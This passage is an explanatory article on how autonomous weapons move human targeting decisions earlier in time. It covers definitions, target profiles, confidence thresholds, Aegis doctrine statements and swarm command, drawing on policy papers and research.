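# How autonomous weapons move human decisions earlier in time

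## What does it mean for a weapon's decisions to be made early?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging means using force against a particular target, by firing at it or flying into it with a warhead. Only some of these weapons use artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news site Anews points out. They may be drones, fixed guns or munitions that circle over an area until their sensors detect something.

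People still make decisions about force when they use an autonomous weapon. Officials decide what it is for, engineers write its software, and a commander decides where and when to release it. Most of those decisions come well before the strike, and a few come many years before it. Lead time is the time between a human decision and the strike it governs. It is about a second when a soldier aims a rifle and fires, but it may be a decade when an engineer chooses the radio signal that a missile will home in on.

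### What counts as autonomous

The definition above is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update that directive, so its definition may change.

Diplomats in Geneva have worked on their own definition in a United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS). The group's draft *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and the omission of "identify" became one of the most debated issues of a week of talks, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors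 disarmament meetings. The chair then restored the word and added a clause saying that the definition still covers a weapon if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. Without that clause, a government could argue that a weapon was not autonomous because whoever set the parameters had already identified the target, perhaps months earlier.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if a pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires, because the decision and the strike are only moments apart, even if the pilot is thousands of kilometres away. It makes little difference if the drone flies itself. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) separates four functions of a weapon (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility) and shows that each can be autonomous without the others. A precision-guided munition steers itself to a target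 that a person chose. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but it stays in place and a person controls the trigger.

Software that only recommends targets is also different. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* describes the American military's Maven Smart System, which connects operators with sensor feeds and algorithms to support their decisions. As long as a person weighs each recommendation and orders each strike, that person still chooses the target. But an officer who accepts every recommendation without reading it has left the choice to the software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon system itself.

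Some weapons can do more than their users let them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on whether to engage. Whether the Altius counts as autonomous depends on the definition. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, which seems to fit the Altius. But the chair of the Geneva talks said in September 2026, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript, that the group's definition is based on what a system is capable of doing. The timing of human decisions depends more on how a weapon is used than on what it can do. The last human decision comes close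 to the strike when the Altius waits for an operator's consent, but would move back to the launch if its users removed that step.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses three labels. A weapon with a person "in the loop" waits until someone approves the target, while one with a person "on the loop" goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. "Out of the loop" means that nobody intervenes after activation, perhaps because the radio link is gone or nobody is watching. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The supervised kind still counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further input, even though an operator can override it.

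All three labels describe what a person can do at the moment of the strike. They leave out what that person knows and what other people decided beforehand.

In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado jet after misidentifying it as an Iraqi missile. The Patriot needed a human decision to launch, so its crew were in the loop. But Bode and Huelss point out in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* (2021) that the crew lacked the information to doubt the system's identification. The people who wrote the Patriot's rules for telling aircraft from missiles arguably had more say in that shot than the crew who approved it.

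American diplomats in Geneva have made a related argument, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote. The diplomats said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, and that people can also exercise judgement through automation. This argument suits the United States, which considers the phrase "human control" too restrictive and avoids it, but the remark about the button is right. Firlej and Taeihagh use such material to distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from control by design, which people exercise when they build and test the machine.

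The term "out of the loop" also covers very different cases, such as a weapon that a crew releases for ten minutes over empty sea and one that roams a city for a week. Nobody intervenes in either, but the people who planned the sea mission knew far more about what their weapon could hit.

### The timeline of decisions

A fuller account must follow the weapon from the first request for it to the explosion. The table gives a plausible lead time for each stage. The times are rough orders of magnitude for a large weapons programme, and a small drone workshop in wartime may complete the first four stages in a few months.

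| Stage | Who decides | What they settle | Plausible lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Military staffs and senior officials | What the weapon is for and which kinds of target it must defeat | 5 to 15 years |
| Design | Engineers in companies and the armed services | Sensors, selection rules, ways to stop the weapon | 2 to 10 years |
| Data labelling and training | Annotators and software engineers | Which recorded examples count as a target | Weeks to several years |
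| Testing and approval | Testers, lawyers and senior officials | Whether the weapon works well enough, and for which uses | Weeks to several years |
| Mission planning | Commanders and their staffs | Area, duration, kinds of target, number of engagements | Hours to days |
| Launch | A commander or operator | Whether to activate the weapon now | Seconds to hours |
| Engagement | The machine, sometimes with a human supervisor | Which object to strike, and when | Seconds or less for a supervisor's veto |

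In the United States, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and the weapons need approval again before the armed forces field them. In the first review, before the finished weapon exists, the officials must verify that its design and planned use, including the logic for selecting and engaging targets, account for risks to things that are not targets.

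Labelling training images is also a decision about force, even though it looks like clerical work. If annotators mark every man of military age in a set of images as a combatant, software trained on those images may treat such men as targets years later. JURIST reports that the State of Palestine gave a similar warning to the Geneva group in 2023.

An order can shorten the approval stage. On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, signed a memorandum on counter-drone weapons and sensors. Under the memorandum, lawyers should complete their reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and officials should cut some other approvals for tested systems to days or weeks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Not all of these systems are autonomous, but the memorandum shows how much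 the length of the approval stage depends on policy. A shorter approval stage brings earlier choices closer to the first strike and leaves less time to find mistakes in them.

The lead time between a design decision and a strike keeps growing for as long as the weapon stays in service. If nobody changes the software, an engineer's choice from 2026 still governs a strike in 2036. Early decisions also have wider effects than later ones. A launch order covers one mission, whereas a single requirement or labelling rule affects every copy of the weapon, wherever people use it.

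### A kind of target and a particular target

Earlier decisions are also more general. An engineer or planner can decide that the weapon should attack "radars that emit this signal", while an officer watching a screen can decide to attack "that radar, now". With an autonomous weapon, people choose the kind of target and the machine selects the particular one. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that attacks radar emitters, already worked this way.

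The engineer expresses the kind of target as a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics the weapon uses to identify a target. A planner then adds limits, so the resulting instruction is "strike whatever matches profile P, inside area A, before time T". The planner knows P, A and T but may not know how many objects will match, which ones they will be, or what will be beside them. One of the radars may be next to a clinic, and friendly troops may have captured another that morning. An officer who picks out one radar at least has a chance to notice. As Anews puts it, the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

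The Pentagon draws its line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in nearly the same place. Under its directive, an operator who selects a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group, and a weapon limited to that group is semi-autonomous. Choosing a model of tank does not count, because a model is only a general class. The chair of the Geneva group explained its text in similar terms, contrasting a formation that military personnel have picked out with a category within which the system determines what to strike. A weapon still falls under the definition if personnel choose such a category in advance.

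Time can erode this distinction. A "fire and forget" missile homes in on its target without further guidance from the crew, and its seeker responds only to a kind of object. The Pentagon still counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in view when the seeker switches on are the ones an operator selected. The crew does this through aim and timing.

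When more time passes between a decision and an attack, the weapon's targets can differ from the one people chose. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm, a group of machines that coordinate with one another and take commands as a group, at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The officers chose to attack the formation, but if the drones now search the area for single tanks, they are looking for anything that fits a type of target, and nobody has made a new decision. The article says it is unclear whether the Pentagon's rules would allow this search, and the directive does not specify how closely a specific target group must stay together.

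### Distance in space, and three legal duties

Autonomous weapons move human judgement away from the strike in space as well as in time. Bode and Huelss describe three kinds of distance that these weapons increase. Physical distance shields operators from danger, emotional distance separates them from the reality of combat, and cognitive distance is the loss of the ability to question the machine's output. Remote piloting already created much of the physical distance, as Bode and Huelss acknowledge, but a drone pilot can still look at the target before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the people who shape the strike may work in a software company or a ministry, and they may have finished their work before the war began, when there was no target to look at.

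The law of armed conflict applies to their work anyway. In its draft the GGE on LAWS placed the obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, and expressly not on machines. Three duties matter most for the choice of targets:

- Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.
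- Precautions are the duties to verify targets, limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful.

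## What does the software settle before launch?

A soldier can interpret these duties as events unfold, but an autonomous weapon has only the software that people fix before a mission begins, meaning its code, trained models, target data and settings. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a book chapter on criminal law and autonomous machines, notes that many rules of war are hard to turn into algorithms because they leave room for interpretation and depend on context. Programmers tend to know these rules less well than, say, traffic law, so they may need help from military lawyers and operators.

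An engineer's instructions have to refer to things that a sensor can measure and a processor can calculate, so "spare civilians" would not work as an instruction. In practice, people write four kinds of content. The table shows how the work is typically divided, though this varies between weapons.

| Content | Who usually writes it | When | What a commander may still change at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
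| Target profiles and libraries | Engineers and intelligence analysts | During development, with later updates | Which stored types of target are active |
| Trained recognisers and their thresholds | Annotators and software engineers | Months or years before the mission | Nothing in the model, but perhaps a choice between tested thresholds |
| Behaviour rules | Engineers write the options and mission planners choose among them | During development, then hours or days before the mission | Target priorities, permitted behaviours, the fallback if something fails |
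| Limits | Engineers set the maximum, and commanders set the values for the mission | During development, then hours or days before the mission | Area, duration and number of strikes, up to the maximum |

### Target profiles and libraries

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes how American autonomous weapons use target profiles. The software compares sensor readings with a library of approved targets, and if nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. The weapon can therefore attack an object only if people have added an entry that fits it. A narrow entry, such as the exact pulse pattern of one radar, fits few other things, while a broad one, such as "large warm vehicle", would also fit a bus.

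The American CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, was anchored to the sea floor with a sonar pointing upwards, and it released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Its target profile was narrow, because the software excluded surface ships and responded only to a particular type of acoustic signature. Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, but two of his reasons are unrelated to the software. There were no civilian objects under water where the mine was meant to operate, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them, although one that strayed into a minefield would have had only the target profile to protect it.

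A commander can usually shrink a library more easily than extend it, because switching off an entry takes a moment, while adding one requires sensor recordings of the new target and fresh tests. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes that planners refine the permitted targets for each phase of an operation, as staffs who coordinate artillery already do. He adds that the Pentagon could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. But he does not want to restrict the weapons to a short list of easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, because that would make them less useful. However, a list of forbidden targets leaves anything its drafters forget open to attack, whereas a list of permitted targets would protect it.

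### Trained models and written rules

Some profiles are written rules. An engineer might specify a radar signal in a certain frequency band that repeats a certain number of times per second. A lawyer can read that rule and object to it, and a tester can check whether any civilian radar matches it.

Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, in rain or half under a net, so engineers train a model instead. They collect thousands of images, annotators label the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The trained model then scores each new object by how closely it resembles the objects labelled "tank". Nobody states the criterion, so a lawyer has no written rule, such as "has tracks and a turret", to dispute.

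People still determine the criterion, but through the data and the labels. If annotators have to sort every vehicle into "tank" or "other", someone has to tell them how to label a burnt-out tank, a tracked ambulance, or a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. If the guidelines count anything with a tank's hull as a tank, the model will probably also give high scores to wrecks and to tanks whose crews are surrendering. The choice of images matters as much. If every tank in the collection stands on sand and every lorry on tarmac, the model may score the ground rather than the vehicle.

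*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* lists possible causes of misidentified targets, including poor, missing or incorrect data and differences between the training data and the real setting. Smoke and camouflage make accurate data harder to collect. The chapter also distinguishes labelling errors from faulty algorithms. A programmer's code can work as intended and the weapon can still strike the wrong vehicles because someone else mislabelled the images, which complicates the question of who is liable.

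Labels become more contentious when a model has to predict behaviour. An annotator can in principle check whether an object is a tank, but labelling a film clip "hostile" or "surrendering" requires the kind of judgement that a soldier would otherwise make on the spot.

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must also be able to audit and explain them. Deveraux calls this ambitious for machine learning and suspects that the department may have to rely more on audits after the event. He quotes Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published the monograph, as saying that explainability probably matters more than accuracy for trust in AI-enabled targeting, because it lets commanders assess risks and adjust their controls. Pfaff has a point, since a commander who knows only that a model is right 95% of the time cannot tell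 whether it is likely to be wrong in tonight's conditions. Written rules can be unclear too, because a few hundred of them can interact in ways their writers do not foresee, but someone can at least trace which rule led to a strike.

There is still a serious case for trained models. Work expects better recognition software to reduce the number of misidentified targets. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which such mistakes, most of them made by human operators, accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. The analysis does not show that a model would have done better with the same images.

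### The threshold as a decision about civilian risk

A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the weapon treats an object as a target. Raising the threshold on a weapon that targets tanks makes it strike fewer other objects but miss more tanks. A confidence score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance that the object is a tank.

In an invented example, a weapon passes over 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them tanks, and strikes every vehicle its recogniser flags. At threshold A, the recogniser finds 95% of the tanks and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. At threshold B, it finds 80% of the tanks and wrongly flags 0.2% of the others.

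| Threshold | Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes | Share of strikes that hit tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| B | 20 | 16 | About 2 | 89% |
| B | 4 | About 3 | About 2 | 62% |

At threshold A, about half of the strikes hit the wrong vehicle, even though the error rate is only 2%. The other vehicles outnumber the tanks by 49 to 1, so 2% of them (19.6 of 980) is about as many as 95% of the tanks (19 of 20).

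Moving from A to B lets three more tanks escape and spares about 18 other vehicles, or roughly six for each tank. Whether sparing six vehicles justifies letting one tank escape depends on what the tank would have done and who is in the other vehicles, which is close to the judgment that proportionality requires. An engineer who picks the threshold with the best score on a test set also makes that judgment, possibly without realizing it.

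The last row of the table shows the same software in a place with only four tanks. The number of wrong strikes hardly changes, because there are about as many other vehicles as before. But there are far fewer tanks to hit, so more than a third of the strikes are wrong, compared with about a tenth before. If the tanks have all left, the weapon still makes about two strikes, all of them wrong.

A formula covers all these cases. Let *p* be the share of vehicles that are tanks, *d* the share of tanks that the recogniser finds, and *w* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags. Then

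share of strikes that hit tanks = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

Engineers can estimate *d* and *w* in tests before the weapon enters service, but they cannot know *p*, which depends on the place and the day. The commander's staff may have a fair idea of *p* but may never have seen *d* and *w*. Unless somebody combines the three numbers before launch, nobody knows what the threshold means for the people on the road. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that *d* and *w* stay the same away from the test range.

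A manufacturer could lock the threshold or let the commander choose between A and B. With that choice, the commander could apply local knowledge, but could also switch to A out of frustration that the weapon was finding too few tanks.

### Behaviour rules

Behaviour rules determine what the weapon does once the recogniser has flagged something. They also cover how it searches, how several weapons divide up targets, and when it aborts.

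The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested such rules in December 2020 in its Golden Horde programme. An F-16 released two small bombs that could exchange data by radio. Their sensors detected a GPS jammer, but it was not the highest-priority target under the constraints a mission planner had loaded beforehand. The bombs' software then identified the two highest-priority targets. Neither bomb hit them. Someone had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs fell on a preset fail-safe location.

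People had made several decisions about that flight before takeoff. Engineers had written the algorithms the bombs used to coordinate, and the planner had supplied the constraints on what the bombs could attack. Choosing the fail-safe location was also a targeting decision, and it turned out to be the one that mattered. The location of such a point makes little difference on a test range, but in a war somebody would have to make sure the place was still empty when the bombs arrived.

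In a second test the following February, four bombs dealt with a target that appeared during the flight, following predetermined rules without real-time human intervention, according to AFCEA's *Networked Munitions Take Flight*. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* (2022) explains that the rules set out which actions are acceptable and what should happen if the weapons find no acceptable option. The planner also supplies a playbook of group behaviours, called plays, which matter most for swarms. AFRL classes these bombs as semi-autonomous, so fully autonomous weapons are not the only ones that rely on rules set before the flight.

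The rule for aborting can be the most important. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon that cannot complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended must stop or request further instructions from an operator. Deveraux takes this to mean that a weapon that cannot reach an operator must return to base or destroy itself. He notes that this hampers units whose communications are jammed, which are the units most likely to want an autonomous weapon.

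### Limits on area, time and number

At launch, a commander has more influence over the limits than over the other three kinds of content. The limits also determine how much harm errors in those three can do.

The longer a missile takes to reach a moving target, the larger the area it may have to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew towards the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. A ship that does 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in half an hour, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle covers about 2,800. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other ships the missile may come across.

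The Pentagon faced this problem with LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt for mobile missile launchers. LOCAAS could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its target library. It could search a larger area when targets were closer, because it had more fuel left. The weapon passed its tests, but Work reports that the department never fielded it because its leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially over larger areas or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator step in, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

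A cap on the number of strikes limits the total damage, but each strike is as likely to be wrong as before. If the commander in the invented example allows only five strikes among the 1,000 vehicles with 20 tanks, threshold A leads to an average of about 2.5 wrong strikes and threshold B to about 0.5.

Limits on area protect civilians best when everything inside the boundary is a lawful target. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva group, which Deveraux quotes, the United States argued that using a weapon that can operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex resembles firing artillery at the same complex. The comparison is fair if planners check who else may be inside. It does not help with a weapon that searches a road or a town, where the commander's boundary also encloses civilians. In its 2023 report, the Geneva group called on states to limit the types of target and the duration, geographical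 scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Deveraux would turn such limits into a planning checklist that also covers flight paths and how long a weapon may operate without human contact.

### Rules from the manufacturer and rules from the crew

The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado could choose among a few modes, but designers had written the rules for each mode years earlier. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, contrasts this with Aegis, the system that many US warships use to defend themselves against aircraft and missiles. An Aegis crew writes many of the rules itself, in small programs that the Navy calls doctrine statements.

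Months before the ship sails, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission, the intelligence and the region, and recommends a set of statements to the captain for approval. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may carry different statements from one bound for the western Pacific, because Iranian and Chinese missiles differ. When the ship arrives, the crew runs the statements with the power to the weapons switched off, to see whether anything in the area would trigger a launch in peacetime. After that, the captain can activate a statement in seconds.

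Each statement also fixes how much the crew has to do. In manual mode, sailors carry out the whole engagement. Semi-Auto calculates part of the firing solution, and Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person still has to fire in both. Under Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any threat that meets the statement's parameters unless someone stops it. A captain can combine these modes, for example by using Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to react.

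Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage, had his sailors demonstrate the modes in a simulator. The manual shot took less than a minute, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, an officer kept a hand on the key that disables the weapons and turned it back as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, but he wanted doctrine tested and ready because a watch of ten or twelve people can miss something when many missiles arrive at once.

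Only the captain may activate doctrine or delegate that power, and the delegation has to be in writing. *Battle Orders*, a US Navy training presentation, tells captains to state in their written orders how much latitude the officer on watch has to release weapons. The person who approves the rules therefore also knows the mission and answers for the ship. Galluch had 18 years of experience when he took command of the Ramage, while the officer who made the decision in the Patriot's first friendly-fire shooting was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

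*Army of None* reports that Aegis has had a good safety record in recent decades, but crew-written rules may not be the main reason. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's review of the Patriot shootings, also credits constant use at sea, costly training and commanders' fear of another accident. An army that copied the doctrine statements without the training might end up with worse rules than the manufacturer's.

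The manufacturer has a role in Aegis too. Crews write their statements on top of software that others built, and they depend on others to explain it. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for technical manuals, requires a volume on the capabilities and limitations of a ship's combat system to help crews develop doctrine. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes how the Navy responded to lessons from American ships fighting off Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The Navy sent ships advice on tactics and new ways to configure their systems, while a Navy office and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, looked for technical fixes to put into Aegis updates.

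Both levels can now move faster. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2025), the head of the Navy's surface forces said in January 2025 that retrieving and analysing a ship's data took about 40 days after the first Red Sea engagement, but now took little more than 48 hours. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that the Navy had used this feedback loop for quick updates 55 times in 15 months.

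A trained recogniser is harder for a crew to change than a doctrine statement. Sailors can write a new doctrine statement on board and test it against the traffic around them. To change what a model classifies as a tank, they would need to collect and label new images, then retrain and retest the model, which few units in the field could do. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and that the military should therefore certify such systems before it awards the contract. Aegis is a partial exception, because its designers left many of the rules for the crew to write.

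## Why do large numbers of machines push human decisions earlier?

Ten or twelve people stand watch over the air defences of a single Aegis warship, whereas one person may have to command a swarm of a hundred machines. That person cannot judge each machine's situation as it arises, because there are too many machines and they may act too fast or lose their radio link. Engineers and planners therefore have to make more of the decisions before the mission begins.

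### How many robots can one person run?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at the same time the fan-out. They usually estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go on working usefully without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use as a measure of its autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to give the robot new instructions. A simple estimate is

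fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle seven robots, because there is time to instruct six others before the first needs help again. For the operator to handle 100 robots that each need 10 seconds of attention, each would have to work alone for 990 seconds, or sixteen and a half minutes. If each could still work alone for only 60 seconds, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds to instruct each one.

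Someone who checks 100 drones in turn over ten minutes has six seconds for each, and each drone then goes unwatched for nearly ten minutes. Six seconds may be enough to see that a drone is still flying, but hardly enough to work out whether the lorry beneath it belongs to an army or a farmer.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, base the estimate on a robot's activity time, which is how long it can act effectively on one command, instead of its neglect time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, examined how a robot's autonomy and interface design determine how much time an operator has left for other robots. A better interface shortens each interaction, but a person still needs a few seconds to understand what is going on. Designers therefore have to rely mostly on autonomy for a large group, and someone has to write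 instructions in advance for every extra minute that a machine works alone.

Even seven robots may be an overestimate. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested a new model against the two most common ones and found that both older models predicted too many robots. Their paper, *Fan-Out Revisited*, argues that a robot's abilities set only an upper limit. The more a person misjudges those abilities, the further the number of robots they actually manage falls below that limit. An operator who does not trust a robot to work alone for a minute will presumably check on it sooner.

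Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, adds that the older models cover only interactions between one person and one robot. A swarm commander can address many machines with one order, so the formula does not limit the size of a swarm, but it does explain why nobody can run a large one by instructing the machines one at a time.

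People also find it hard to watch a group of machines. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. They were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next than when its size stayed the same. When it shrank by only two, accuracy hardly changed, but people tended to rate their workload at least as high as when the swarm had stayed at that smaller size. Several participants described relief when the number dropped, but some of the effort seemed to carry over from the larger swarm.

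Hunt and colleagues call the results for small changes modest, and they recruited participants online instead of using trained operators. They also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, which would leave the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems, neither of which participants had to do in the experiment.

### Choosing plays instead of directing machines

Giving one order to a whole group takes about as long for 100 machines as for ten. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* builds on this by separating three jobs: a commander gives single orders to the entire team, operators instruct individual robots, and coordinators manage robots that depend on one another.

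The commander of a large swarm spends little time directing machines and mostly selects plays, which are group behaviours that engineers and planners write in advance. For a play such as "search this block", the commander might choose the block and the number of drones. The engineers and planners have already decided how the drones spread out, what they look for and what they do when they find it. If the play ends in a strike, these decisions include much of what a soldier would otherwise judge on the spot.

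*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes five ways to command a swarm. All five depend on earlier work by other people, as the table shows.

| Way of commanding | What the commander provides | What other people must write beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level commands | A simple task, such as "go to area B and look for red things" | What counts as a red thing, and how to search |
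| Higher-level intent | A goal, such as "secure the perimeter" | How the machines turn the goal into tasks |
| Behaviour selection | A choice from a library of behaviours | Every behaviour in the library |
| Collaborative autonomy | Approval or rejection of actions that the machines propose | How the machines arrive at their proposals |
| Setting parameters | Limits in space and time | What the machines do inside those limits |

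Behaviour selection is the closest to choosing plays. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare the person in this arrangement to a switch. The commander can pick a behaviour before the mission or change it during the mission, but has to understand what each one will look like in practice. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also compare the library of behaviours to an army's standard operating procedures, which make people's responses fairly predictable. But the library may contain nothing suitable for a situation its authors did not expect.

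An officer might tell soldiers to "secure the perimeter", and they would already know roughly what the phrase means. For machines to follow the same order, engineers must first give them some way to work out its meaning. The shorter the order, the more of its meaning depends on that earlier work, so giving orders as higher-level intent may leave the commander less freedom than it seems to.

Collaborative autonomy leaves the commander the most decisions during the mission. In CODE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, uncrewed vehicles recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve or reject them, or send the vehicles to collect more data. This works if there are few recommendations and the communications link holds. If a hundred vehicles were making recommendations, the supervisor would again have only a few seconds to consider each one. CODE's manager did not regard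 it as a swarm project.

The US Air Force faced the same change when it began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones that aircraft release in flight. Planners wanted a flight plan for every drone, but the drones work out their paths as they fly, so planners had to define a box of airspace instead. A box is a reasonable way to prevent collisions with other aircraft, but using one to limit attacks would not protect civilians inside it.

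### Group behaviour that nobody specified

Someone or something still has to decide which machine does what. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four arrangements, which differ in where the order goes:

- Under centralised control, one robot receives the order and gives each of the others its task.
- Under hierarchical control, several robots act as squad leaders and pass instructions on to their squads.
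- Under ensemble-level control, every robot receives the same order and works out its own part.
- Under behavioural control, every robot carries the same kind of library, and the order tells it which behaviour to run.

A central robot makes the swarm easier to predict, but an enemy who destroys it may cripple the rest. Designers can set a rule for replacing it, such as passing control to the robot with the lowest tail number, as long as that robot has the equipment to lead. Ensemble-level control has no such weak point, but the commander may not know in advance what individual machines will do.

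The robots can also divide tasks by auction. If a commander orders a swarm to destroy a radar, for example, each drone could transmit a bid based on its distance, fuel and warhead, and the drone with the best bid would attack. Because the commander has chosen the target, the software decides only which drone attacks it. That seems harmless as long as any of the drones would do.

Now suppose that interference splits the swarm into two groups that cannot communicate. Each group holds its own auction and sends its own winner. The second drone arrives two minutes after the first, when people have come to help the wounded. The second strike results from a sensible bidding rule and a broken link, though no engineer told the drones to strike the same place twice. An engineer could add a rule to prevent this, but would have to think of the problem first.

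Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define emergent behaviour as group behaviour that arises when robots interact, that nobody programmed, and that is hard to explain by looking at one robot. It can be useful because a group may solve problems that its designers could not solve for it. Some of the experts they cite consider it inherently unpredictable, while others think that engineers can predict simple forms and control the rest through careful design and modelling. Designers seemed to have no general method for getting from individual rules to the group behaviour they wanted.

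An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, illustrates the trade-off with an order to infantry to "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you". The order is short and lets soldiers adapt to what they find, but their officer cannot predict what each will do. The same is true of a fully decentralised swarm. If the machines can kill, people need to test the rules on the whole group before launch, because testing a single drone would not reveal the double strike in the example.

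### Speed

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 120 metres in the six seconds its commander can give it. By the time the commander has understood the picture and answered, a moving target may have gone round a corner.

The way people command a swarm affects how quickly it responds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect centralised and hierarchical swarms to be slower, because people have to intervene more often and the leading robots have to translate each order and pass it on. A swarm reacts faster if the commander only has to set a goal or pick a ready-made behaviour. A designer who wants speed therefore has a reason to specify more of the swarm's behaviour in software, before the commander gives an order.

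How much speed matters depends on the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that speed and resilience may matter most in an attack meant to overwhelm air defences, while predictability may matter more against soft targets. Air defenders have even less time than attackers, which is a good reason to decide in advance how to stop an incoming missile. An Aegis captain, for example, may let the system fire by itself at cruise missiles. But a swarm that spends an hour searching for parked vehicles could wait another minute for a person to look at what it has found, so speed is a poor reason to decide in advance to strike stationary targets.

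### Jamming and broken links

Waiting for a person to decide works only if the swarm can communicate with that person. An enemy can jam a radio link with noise, spoof it with false signals, or hack it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that the wireless methods common in swarm research are vulnerable to all of these, and that satellite navigation has similar weaknesses. Links also fail without enemy interference, especially under water.

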